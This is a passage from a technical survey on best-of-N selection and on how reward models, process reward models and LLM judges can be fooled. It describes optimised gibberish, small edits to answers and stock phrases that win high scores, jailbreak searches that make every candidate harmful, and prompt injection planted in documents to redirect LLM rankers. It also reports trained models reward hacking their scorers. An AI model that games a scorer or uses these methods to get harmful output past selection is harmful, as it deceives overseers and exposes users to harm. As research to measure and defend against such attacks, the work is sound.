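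Choosing high-scoring answers does not always lower quality. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average. The other 59 showed no such problem, but 32 answers are too few to reveal a flaw that occurs in far fewer than about 3% of answers.

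### Setting the strength of selection with HedgeTune

If quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method does this with a one-time calibration. The developer collects a sample of outputs and gets both the selector's score and a trusted judgement of true quality for each, perhaps from people or from a larger model that is too expensive to run on every query. HedgeTune converts the scores to ranks and finds the N at which the slope of V(N) is zero:

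∫ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

For the rare-flaw example, the solution is 6.2, which rounds to 6. HedgeTune can also tune softer forms of selection, such as picking among the N candidates at random with a probability that rises with the score. Here it sets how steeply the probability rises.

The researchers tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after changing the selector's scores so that higher scores went with lower true quality at the top of the ranking. As the number of candidates (N) grew, the quality of the selected answers rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even when the scores were wrong for only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N from about 50 candidates onward.

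A second experiment used small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, and some of these models were trained with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A larger reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. For the small models, an ordinary search over settings was enough to find a good one. Where a small model's higher scores always went with lower true quality, the best setting ignored the scores. HedgeTune depends on the trusted judgements, and the setting it finds is right only for prompts like those in the calibration sample.

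### Coverage and the cost of more samples

The best N also depends on how often the language model writes good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. They compare the language model's distribution π with a target distribution π* that produces good answers:

C = E[π*(y) / π(y)], averaged over answers y drawn from π*

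If 2% of the model's outputs are correct and the target keeps only those, C = 1/0.02 = 50. A lower C means better coverage.

They then prove a bound on how much worse best-of-N does than the target. Leaving out constant factors and a logarithm, and measuring quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the language model's own outputs for that prompt. The first term falls as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises, because the winner is more likely to be an answer that the scorer has overrated.

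The second term follows from the earlier limit that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most N·ε², and the average size of the error is at most the square root of that. If a scorer is wrong by a full point on 1% of candidates and exact on the rest, ε² is 0.01. The term is then 0.8 at N = 64 and 1 at N = 100, where the bound stops being useful because quality cannot fall by more than 1.

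More samples start to weaken the guarantee when the second term grows faster than the first shrinks. Ignoring the logarithm again, the best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate scorer allows more candidates, and a prompt with few good answers needs more. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow with √(N·ε²), but typical cases can be much milder. In their tests with 8,192 candidates on school mathematics problems, selecting with the smallest of four reward models lowered one language model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while selecting with the two largest raised it by 12% to 13%.

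The researchers propose a selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. It limits how strongly the scores can shift the outputs, independently of the number of candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that it is too conservative in practice because it also suppresses unusual answers that are actually better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* judges methods by how often people would prefer the selected answer, rather than by its average quality, and finds the earlier methods suboptimal by that standard. Ordinary best-of-N remains open to reward hacking under either measure.

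### What changes when someone chooses the prompt

These results concern accidental errors, where the language model happens to write an answer that a scorer trained on limited data overrates, and nobody chose the prompt to cause this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) places such problems under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The paper lists four mechanisms, including "regressional" errors, which resemble the winner's curse, and "extremal" errors, which appear when selection reaches unusual cases. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a separate "adversarial" mechanism, in which adversaries try to game the measure.

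A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide when an adversary can choose the prompts. The bound from Huang and colleagues holds for every prompt, but it depends on the scorer's error on that particular prompt, and developers usually know only the average error over test prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 has a squared error of 1 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.0001. An attacker who finds the bad prompt faces a scorer with a squared error of 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

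The attacker can also change what the language model writes. In the rare-flaw example, 1% of candidates are flawed, so keeping N small gives some protection. If an attack prompt raises the share to 50%, a flawed answer wins 94% of the time with only four candidates. The same prompt may make good answers rare, which worsens coverage.

The assumption that errors do not depend on quality also fails if the attacker finds wording that specifically raises the scores of harmful answers. The errors then no longer average zero among the harmful candidates, so the calculation that assumes independent normal errors gives no reassurance.

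HedgeTune's calibration has the same limitation. The best N for ordinary prompts depends on how rank relates to quality on those prompts, and an attack can reverse that relationship. For the attacker's prompt, it might be best to ignore the scores or refuse to answer.

A small N gives little protection against repeated attempts. At N = 4, the rare flaw reaches the user on about 4% of queries, but over fifty queries it has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

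For any given prompt, best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it would be in a single candidate from the language model, even if the attacker knows everything about the scorer. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance per candidate, best-of-64 has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of returning it per query. An attacker who wants it more often has to send many more queries or find a prompt that makes the language model more likely to write it.

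## How easily can text fool a reward model?

The flawed answers in the rare-flaw example turned up by chance, but an attacker can search for them by repeatedly changing an answer and keeping the changes that raise its score. Researchers have done this to several leading open reward models and found answers that no reader would choose but that score far above good ones. In these experiments the attacker controls the answer itself, whereas the user of a finished product normally writes only the prompt, a restriction that protects some systems much better than others.

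### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, using only the model's scores, not its weights. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A second language model wrote answers to ordinary prompts, and a fixed substitution table swapped every token (a word or part of a word) for another, so the reward model received text that was no longer language. The table was either a random shuffle or the result of a mismatch between two models' vocabularies. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely.

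The researchers tested the result on 100 new prompts, with eight outputs for each, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

| Text scored | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

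The score in the last row is 26.3 points higher than the score in the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. A sister model built on Qwen instead of Llama did little better. It gave the two kinds of gibberish average scores of 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers, and scored them above those answers 98% and 93% of the time.

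Random tokens scored badly before any optimisation. The shuffled text averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5's answers only about 1% of the time, so the high scores came from the search, not from randomness itself. Each training step used 512 scores, so even 100 steps would take more than 50,000. Collecting that many is easy with a downloaded model and much harder through a product that limits requests.

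People can spot gibberish at once. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for bad answers without scrambling the text. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. This attack also needed only the models' scores. They counted it as a success if the target preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

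By that measure, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Training a language model too long against the same targets succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to answers without punctuation.

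### Small changes to a bad answer

An attacker can also start from an existing bad answer and edit it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three kinds of scorer this way that researchers usually study separately. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker sorts those passages, and a reward model scores answers. All three turn text into a number, so the same attacks work on each.

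The reward model test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three bad ones. Each bad answer was edited until it outscored the good one. For the two search models, an irrelevant passage was edited until it ranked first. In a separate test, one unrelated sentence was inserted into a good text, and any rise in the text's score counted as a success.

| Attack | Access needed | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
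|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, and swapped, deleted or repeated words | Scores | 99.7% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Plausible replacement words from a language model | Scores | 100% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Replacement tokens chosen using the weights | White-box | 100% | 97.9% | 95.3% |
| One unrelated sentence | None | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |

White-box access gave no advantage against the reward model. The attack that used plausible words needed 49 steps on average, compared with 94 for the white-box attack. The number of scores an attacker can get matters more than access to the weights. Each step tried up to 256 variants, so 49 steps comes to roughly 12,000 scores per answer. The researchers allowed up to 512 steps and warn that smaller limits make a model look more robust than it is. Some of the successes may be less serious than they look, because an edit that happened to fix a mistake in the bad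 answer would count as a success.

Reward models did better in the last row. Unrelated text rarely raised their scores, though it often raised those of the search models. An attacker with no scores to learn from would need a better method than inserting unrelated text.

Some bad answers outscore good ones even when nobody has searched for text that fools the reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that contains a particular kind of flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, a language model rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students working under attorneys checked the results. The other pairs came from an existing set of difficult comparisons.

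The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. On average, the models preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. Results varied widely across the 13 categories of flaw, and five of the eight models did worse than chance on at least one category. GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, had the worst result. It preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the hacked answer had lost its caveats, but 99% of the time in a closely related category. Larger models were not always more accurate, as the model with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9% and a Skywork model with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

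An attacker who knows about a reward model's weakness can target it, so performance in the worst category is a better guide to security than average performance. For example, someone who wants an investment product to sound safer than it is would benefit from a selector that prefers answers without caveats.

### Scorers that check each step

Process reward models score the individual steps of an argument rather than its overall impression, so they may seem harder to fool. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open process reward models that score mathematical reasoning from 0 to 1.

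In the first test, the researchers changed solutions in ways that should or should not affect their scores. Rephrasing a solution barely changed its score, as expected of a good scorer, but adding a real error did not always lower the score much. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for a Qwen model but only 0.15 for a Skywork model of the same size. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the average scores by only 0.32 and 0.20, respectively.

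In the second test, a white-box attack, the researchers used the reward model's weights to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to other problems.

| Process reward model | Other flawed solutions | With the 100 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
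| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed almost completely, the larger one mostly resisted the attack, and the attack on Qwen backfired. The researchers think the way they combined Qwen's step scores helped it resist. A solution's total is the score of its worst step, so added text does not raise the total unless it changes how the model rates that step. Eight solutions are a small sample, but the difference between the first row and the others is large.

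The third test reversed the result for Qwen, showing that a scorer can withstand one kind of attack and fail badly under another. The researchers trained a small language model on competition problems, with a process reward model's score as its only reward. When Qwen supplied the score, the language model soon wrote only the same stock opening sentence for every problem. That sentence scored 1.0 because it contains no mathematics and so no mistake, but accuracy fell to 0%. When the small Skywork model supplied the score, scores rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never passed about 4%.

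To find out what the small Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers had the trained model's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style thus accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but with accuracy this low, little of it can reflect correct reasoning.

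### Short answers that fool judges

Some products select outputs by asking a general language model for a verdict. Very short answers can fool these judges too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking these as correct.

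Ten answers, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, were tested on five sets of questions. The judge's task should have been easy because it saw the correct answer next to the one it was judging. The test involved no optimisation or special access.

| Judge | Average rate of false passes | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% |
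| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 12% | 58% |
| General-Verifier, trained for this task | 10% | 87% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |

The right-hand column matters more for security, because an attacker can pick the answer that works best. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for the 7-billion-parameter version from 13% to 40%.

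Newer judges do much better on known tricks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried strings from 14 families, mostly from earlier research, on 471 mathematics problems. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one of the strings, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted one on 1.5% of the problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the rest.

A judge that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to strings that are not on the list. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for new strings with a method that requires access to the probabilities a judge assigns to possible next pieces of text. They tried the strings on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one string in the pool got the judge to accept a wrong answer more than 90% of the time. The pools could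 contain hundreds of strings, and a typical single string worked about 30% of the time.

Testing a judge against a fixed list of answers can make it look harder to fool than it is. Zhao and colleagues' ten answers almost never fooled the specialised judge Omni-Judge in this setup, but strings that Li and colleagues had found on other judges fooled it at least 96% of the time on three of the four sets.

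### Why the scores fail

A reward model learns from the answers in its training pairs, and that training does not directly determine how it scores text unlike those answers. Bukharin and colleagues consider this a main reason reward models can be fooled, since human comparisons cover only a small part of what a language model could write.

One of their experiments supports this. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and had the attacker look for answers on which the two disagreed. In every test case, it found an answer that the target scored above average and that a larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, placed near the bottom. Two models trained on the same data thus gave very different scores to the same strange text. Most strange text still scores low, as the random tokens did, but there is so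 much of it that a search can find the exceptions.

A second cause is that people tend to prefer answers that sound fluent, confident and thorough. Good answers often have these features, so a reward model can predict preferences fairly well by rewarding the features themselves. This would explain why some models give higher scores to answers without caveats, and why nearly half of the gain against the small Skywork process reward model came from style. Earlier research also found that reward models give higher scores to long answers, but length cannot explain the failures on Liu and colleagues' legal pairs, where the good and hacked answers were almost equally long.

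The failures of language-model judges are harder to explain. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the two answers to compare, the judge Qwen2.5 72B's average rate of false passes on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. Something about including the question evidently caused these errors. On a set of general reasoning questions, though, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62% to 50%.

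Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about how easily text can fool a reward model, because they mostly compare answers that a language model might normally write. The reward model that preferred gibberish in all 800 tests was at the top of its benchmark. Qwen2.5 72B passed two thirds of the empty answers, even though it agreed closely with human graders on normal ones (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

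Sometimes a more accurate scorer is easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version that other researchers had trained further to check answers. The extra training raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the trained version also accepted one meaningless string on 63% of problems, up from 13%. Robustness can also improve with little change in benchmark accuracy. When Tamber and colleagues trained their reward model on attacked text, the success rate of the simplest edits fell from 93% to 63%, while average benchmark accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.9%.

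### Writing the answer and writing the prompt

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the scored text themselves or trained a model to write it. A chatbot user can't do either and has to get the product's own language model to produce the text.

Language models rarely write text that fools a reward model unless prompted to. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small language model, and only 19 matched any of the 14 families of strings. At that rate, a batch of 64 candidates would contain one about 0.7% of the time, so even a selector that these strings always fooled would rarely pick one.

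In the same study, researchers trained language models against judges with known weaknesses and found no exploitation unless they first planted the strings in the training data. They multiplied how often the language model wrote each string by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the string with the highest product was the first to be exploited. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right string in only six. This matches the earlier formula for an attack on a selector. Tests that feed text straight to a scorer measure only how often it accepts the text, not how often a language model would write it.

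The text also has to contain something the attacker wants. Gibberish could spoil a product's answers, but it would not explain how to make a weapon or persuade a customer to buy anything. The attacker usually needs to combine a bad answer with text that raises its score, which is harder. When Li and colleagues added their strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution with them, the average success rate was 58% against Omni-Judge, 28% against a small Llama judge and at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges. Length can also be an obstacle. With mismatched vocabularies, the gibberish needed nearly all of its 2,048 tokens to work against the Llama-based model. When it was cut to 1,792 tokens, its average score was about 7, well below that of GPT-5's answers.

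Users also rarely see the scores that guided these searches, so an attack developed on a public reward model would have to transfer to the one in use. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Attacks by Bukharin and colleagues transferred weakly or not at all between the three large reward models. Li and colleagues had more success within the Llama family. Strings they found using a 3-billion-parameter judge made a 70-billion-parameter reward model give at least 4 out of 5 to 81% of answers that should have scored low, compared with 38% without an attack.

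These obstacles are smaller or absent in some products. In a search engine, outsiders write the text that the model scores. Tamber and colleagues describe corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages to a collection so that they rank highly for chosen queries. Their results for retrievers and rerankers therefore apply quite directly, provided the attacker can get scores from the system or a good surrogate. Outsiders also write the text when a judge compares submissions from different people. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), lists an attack in which injected text makes the judge select the attacker's response.

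Agents are an intermediate case. An agent that quotes a web page or copies code from a public project can put an outsider's exact words into the candidate outputs that the selector scores. The outsider still can't choose the surrounding text and may not know whether the agent will quote the words.

The product's own language model can also narrow the gap if developers trained it against the same reward model that now selects its outputs. It may already produce the kind of text that the reward model scores too highly, as in the training runs by Tiwari and colleagues.

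Finally, many language models will repeat text when a user asks them to. How much this helps the attacker depends on how the product uses the scores. Suppose a phrase adds three points to any answer that contains it, and it appears in all four candidates from the bank example. Candidate C, the unhelpful advice about a lost card, rises from 0.4 to 3.4 and passes a threshold filter with a cut-off of 2. Under best-of-N, D still wins because every score rises equally. To make C win, the attacker needs the phrase to appear in C but not in D, so that C's 3.4 beats D's 3.1.

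## Can a prompt make a harmful candidate win?

A chatbot user who wants a harmful answer usually controls only the prompt. The prompt gets a harmful answer past a selector only if the language model writes at least one harmful candidate and the selector prefers it to any harmless ones. Most jailbreak research concerns the first condition, and few studies have measured the second separately.

### When every candidate is harmful

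Suppose a prompt gets a chatbot to write four phishing emails, and the reward model scores them −1.5, −2.2, −3.0 and −4.1. Best-of-4 delivers the email that scored −1.5. The low scores may reflect that all four are bad, but best-of-N uses only how the emails rank. A threshold filter with a cut-off of 0 would block all four.

Let h be the share of the language model's candidates for a given prompt that are harmful. A perfect selector delivers a harmful candidate only when all N are harmful, which happens with probability h^N. The worst possible selector delivers one whenever at least one exists, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − h)^N. Any real selector that has to choose one of the candidates falls between these two. The table shows the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user when N is 8.

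| Harmful share of candidates (h) | Perfect selector | Random choice | Worst selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |

The choice of selector matters most when a prompt produces both harmful and harmless candidates. If an attacker can make nearly all the candidates harmful, the selector makes little difference, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about it.

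Sampling many answers can meet the first condition without a clever prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and generated 100 answers to each. For half of the requests, a strict evaluator counted at least one answer as harmful. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also reports that success rises with the number of answers, and that much of the increase comes between small and moderate numbers. Both studies count a request as a success if any answer is harmful, so they show what a bad selector could deliver, though a good one might never deliver it.

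### Three routes

An attacker can try to make most or all of the candidates harmful. This is an ordinary jailbreak applied to N samples, and it targets only the language model.

A prompt can also change an answer's score because a reward model scores the answer together with the prompt. The same refusal can score well after one prompt and badly after another.

Finally, an attacker can plant text in a web page, document or product listing that the system reads. If the text reaches the scorer, it may make the scorer favour one candidate over the others. In the web-agent experiment described earlier, a hostile caption reached the value function or the evaluator this way.

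One attack can combine several of these routes. A prompt that disguises a harmful request may lead both the language model to comply and the reward model to score the harmful response highly. Studies that report only the final success rate can't separate the two effects.

### Making the candidates more alike

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that generate several candidate answers and select one. It argues that these systems depend on variety, because a selector can avoid a harmful answer only if the candidates include a harmless one. The paper's automated search, RefDiv, rewrites a harmful request to make the candidates both more alike and more compliant.

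The search requires access to every candidate, including those a finished product would discard, but not to the reward model's scores. With the study's settings, it tried about 800 versions of each request and generated eight candidates per version, or about 6,400 answers per request. The requests came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 harmful instructions.

The table compares the attack success rates of RefDiv and AutoDAN, an earlier attack that does not try to reduce variety. PairRM is a general reward model that compares answers in pairs. The researchers describe the other two reward models as safety-specific.

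| Reward model and N | AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 8B | RefDiv on Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN on Gemma 3 27B | RefDiv on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 2 | 35.6% | 35.7% | 70.3% | 90.5% |
| PairRM, 8 | 36.8% | 46.5% | 74.9% | 92.6% |
| PairRM, 16 | 36.5% | 47.3% | 72.4% | 93.6% |
| deberta-v3-large-v2, 8 | 17.0% | 27.0% | 64.0% | 86.8% |
| ToxiGuardRail, 8 | 20.1% | 30.1% | 84.8% | 95.6% |

Generating more candidates did not help the defender. A different reward model lowered RefDiv's success on Llama from 46.5% to 27.0%. ToxiGuardRail, which was trained specifically to detect harmful text, lowered success on Llama but raised it on Gemma. On two other language models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time with every reward model.

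The researchers also tested a tree search in which the system criticises and revises its answers and a language model judges the results. RefDiv succeeded 96.7% of the time on Llama, about twice its rate under best-of-8, and AutoDAN reached 83.1%. More computation at runtime went with much less safety on this measure, although the revisions might also have removed the stock refusal phrases that the study used to recognise failed attacks.

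Nahin and colleagues tested transfer by sending commercial models prompts that had succeeded on open ones. The highest success rate on OpenAI's o3-mini was 34%, with prompts developed on Llama, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable of the five models tested. These results show that the prompts can jailbreak other language models, but they are little evidence about selectors, because it is not publicly known whether a learned scorer chose those models' outputs.

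### How much of the success is due to selection?

To test whether best-of-N made these models less safe than giving a single answer, the best way would be to run the same prompts with no selector, or with a random choice among the candidates. Nahin and colleagues did neither, and their smallest test used two candidates and PairRM, so the study does not establish that best-of-N reduced safety.

RefDiv's search ignores the reward model, so the pools should have been similar whichever reward model did the selecting. If so, at most 27.0% of the requests to Llama produced pools in which every candidate counted as harmful, because any selector would have failed on those. PairRM failed on 46.5%. For at least 19.5% of the requests, or about two fifths of its failures, it therefore selected a harmful candidate when a harmless one was probably available. On Qwen3 and Mistral, where the choice of reward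 model hardly mattered, the pools must have contained almost nothing harmless.

AutoDAN's success rate on Llama stayed between 35.6% and 36.8% as N rose from 2 to 16. The rate would have fallen as N grew if PairRM had consistently favoured refusals, and risen if it had consistently favoured harmful answers. PairRM may have ranked the two about equally, in which case removing it would have changed little. It may also have favoured refusals on some requests and harmful answers on others, so that the effects cancelled out.

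RefDiv's success rate on Llama rose by about 12 percentage points as N increased. But the researchers ran the search again for each N, and a larger pool gives the search more information about each prompt, so the increase could have come from better prompts rather than from selection.

The role of diversity is also less certain than the title implies. Nahin and colleagues measured it with Shannon entropy, which here is lower when the candidates repeat the same words. Entropy and attack success were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.61 to −0.84 depending on the model, but entropy was only about 2% to 5% lower when attacks succeeded. The search pushed candidates toward both compliance and similarity, so the correlation cannot show which one mattered. Eight nearly identical refusals would also have low entropy, but they would be safe. A selector fails when every candidate is harmful, however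 varied the candidates are.

The absolute success rates are probably too high, because the study counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with an evaluator that also checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. With that evaluator, measured success fell from 86% to 46% for AutoDAN on Qwen3 8B, and from 96.0% to 2.7% for attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Many of the translated requests had only confused the model. In 31 of 50 final answers, one model had translated the request back into English instead of carrying it out.

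The stricter evaluator can make mistakes too, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against human judgements. But phrase matching could especially overstate RefDiv's success, since the search steers candidates toward sounding compliant. AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50. The reward models in Nahin and colleagues' study were weak by current standards. All three date from 2023, ToxiGuardRail has only 124 million parameters, and the deberta model agreed with human preferences 69% of the time on one set of comparisons about helpfulness and harm.

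### Measuring selection on its own

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, kept the candidate answers fixed to isolate the selector's effect. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts from AdvBench and two similar benchmarks. A guard model removed answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A second classifier then labeled the selected answer as harmful or not.

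A harmful answer can win in two ways, and the researchers counted them separately:

P(harmful answer delivered) = P(no safe candidate is left) + P(both kinds are left and a harmful one scores highest)

Both terms cover only the cases where at least one candidate passed the guard model. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the delivered answers were harmful. With 256 candidates and the Beaver reward model, the share rose to 13.4%. With a newer Skywork model in place of Beaver and nothing else changed, the share fell to 6.8%.

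At 256 candidates, the first term was 1.6% for both reward models, because it depends only on the pool and the guard model. The second was 11.7% for Beaver and 5.3% for Skywork. So in most failures, a safe answer was available but the reward model ranked a harmful one above it. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the rate near its original level, so the larger pool alone did not cause Beaver's increase.

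The prompts in this experiment were harmful, but nobody had optimised them against either reward model. The 11.7% therefore reflects Beaver's ordinary errors. An attacker who could find prompts on which the reward model ranks answers badly might cause a much higher error rate.

Wachi and colleagues also proved that adding candidates can eventually make a harmful result almost certain, even if the guard model rarely errs. This happens when the harmful answers that get past the guard model are more likely than safe ones to receive extreme scores, as the flawed answers were in the rare-flaw example. Skywork's rate fell as the number of candidates grew to 256, but it may not keep falling in larger pools.

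A selector can also protect against a jailbreak that targets only the language model. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) included the comparison that Nahin and colleagues left out. They attacked Llama 3 8B by writing the first words of its answer, which requires more control than most chatbot users have. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 89.7% of the requests in one collection and 66.0% in another. Best-of-N with a small guard model as the scorer reduced these rates to 58.2% and 28.5%. Two kinds of tree search with the same scorer and amount of computing helped less because they spent much of the computing on scoring unfinished answers.

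The scorer in that experiment rated safety, whereas PairRM and Beaver mostly reward answers that people like. The attack also was not designed to fool the scorer. Selection can substantially reduce harm under those conditions, but more than half of the attacks on the first collection still succeeded.

### Changing how the scorer reads an answer

Suppose a user plainly asks for a phishing email, and a reward model scores a refusal 2.0 and a harmful answer 0.5. The user then rewrites the request to look legitimate. If the reward model has learned to give helpful answers high scores, it may now score the refusal 0.6 and the same harmful answer 1.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how rewording a prompt can reverse the ranking of two unchanged answers.

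A prompt can make a harmful candidate win only by changing the gap between the two scores. Raising every score equally, as with the repeated phrase in the bank example, would help an attacker only against a threshold filter.

Reward models respond to details of the prompt that should not matter. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made five kinds of harmless changes to prompts, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and measured each reward model's confidence in the better answer while keeping the answers the same. On ordinary chat questions, at least one of the five changes significantly lowered confidence in 15 of the 26 models tested. The effects were mostly modest, and changes to the answers themselves, such as translating them or replacing words with synonyms, usually had larger effects. Lower confidence doesn't always reverse a ranking, and random noise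 is a much weaker test than a deliberate search for changes that would reverse it.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *reWordBench*. They added well-known jailbreak text to prompts that each had a refusal and a harmful answer, then checked whether reward models now preferred the harmful answer. This was one of 28 kinds of change in their benchmark, some of which also altered the answers. Across all the changes applied to safety questions, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model they had trained fell from 84.6% to 75.3%. That average suggests safety rankings are fragile, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a jailbreak prompt.

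An attacker may also find a reward model hard to steer. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models follow a preference stated in the prompt, such as a request for a precise legal definition or a casual explanation. Two recent Skywork models averaged only 70% and 68%. If a reward model often fails to follow stated preferences, a prompt may affect its rankings unpredictably. An attacker who sees only the delivered answer would struggle to tell whether an attempt failed because the language model refused or because the selector chose a different answer.

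### Planted text that reaches a judge

The strongest evidence that text can influence a selector comes from language models used as judges. These models receive several candidates at once, with instructions to pick the best, and may treat text inside a candidate as part of those instructions. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) calls a judge robust if its verdict stays the same after someone adds text to one of the answers.

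*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that choose the document most relevant to a search query. It reproduced and extended *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), a study of the same attacks. In each trial, a model chose among four documents. The researchers then planted text in one it had not chosen and asked again. The attack succeeded if the model switched to that document. The planted text either told the model what to pick or redefined what counted as relevant.

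The attacker didn't need access to the models' weights or have to search for special wording. The table gives results from about 4,000 trials per attack on one set of web searches.

| Model choosing among four documents | Text that demands selection | Text that redefines relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | almost 100% |
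| Llama 3.3 70B | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Flan-T5 XL, 3B | 6% | 5% |

Larger models were generally easier to mislead, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably, including ones they should ignore. One exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, which followed one kind of planted text in 99.9% of trials when comparing two documents, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

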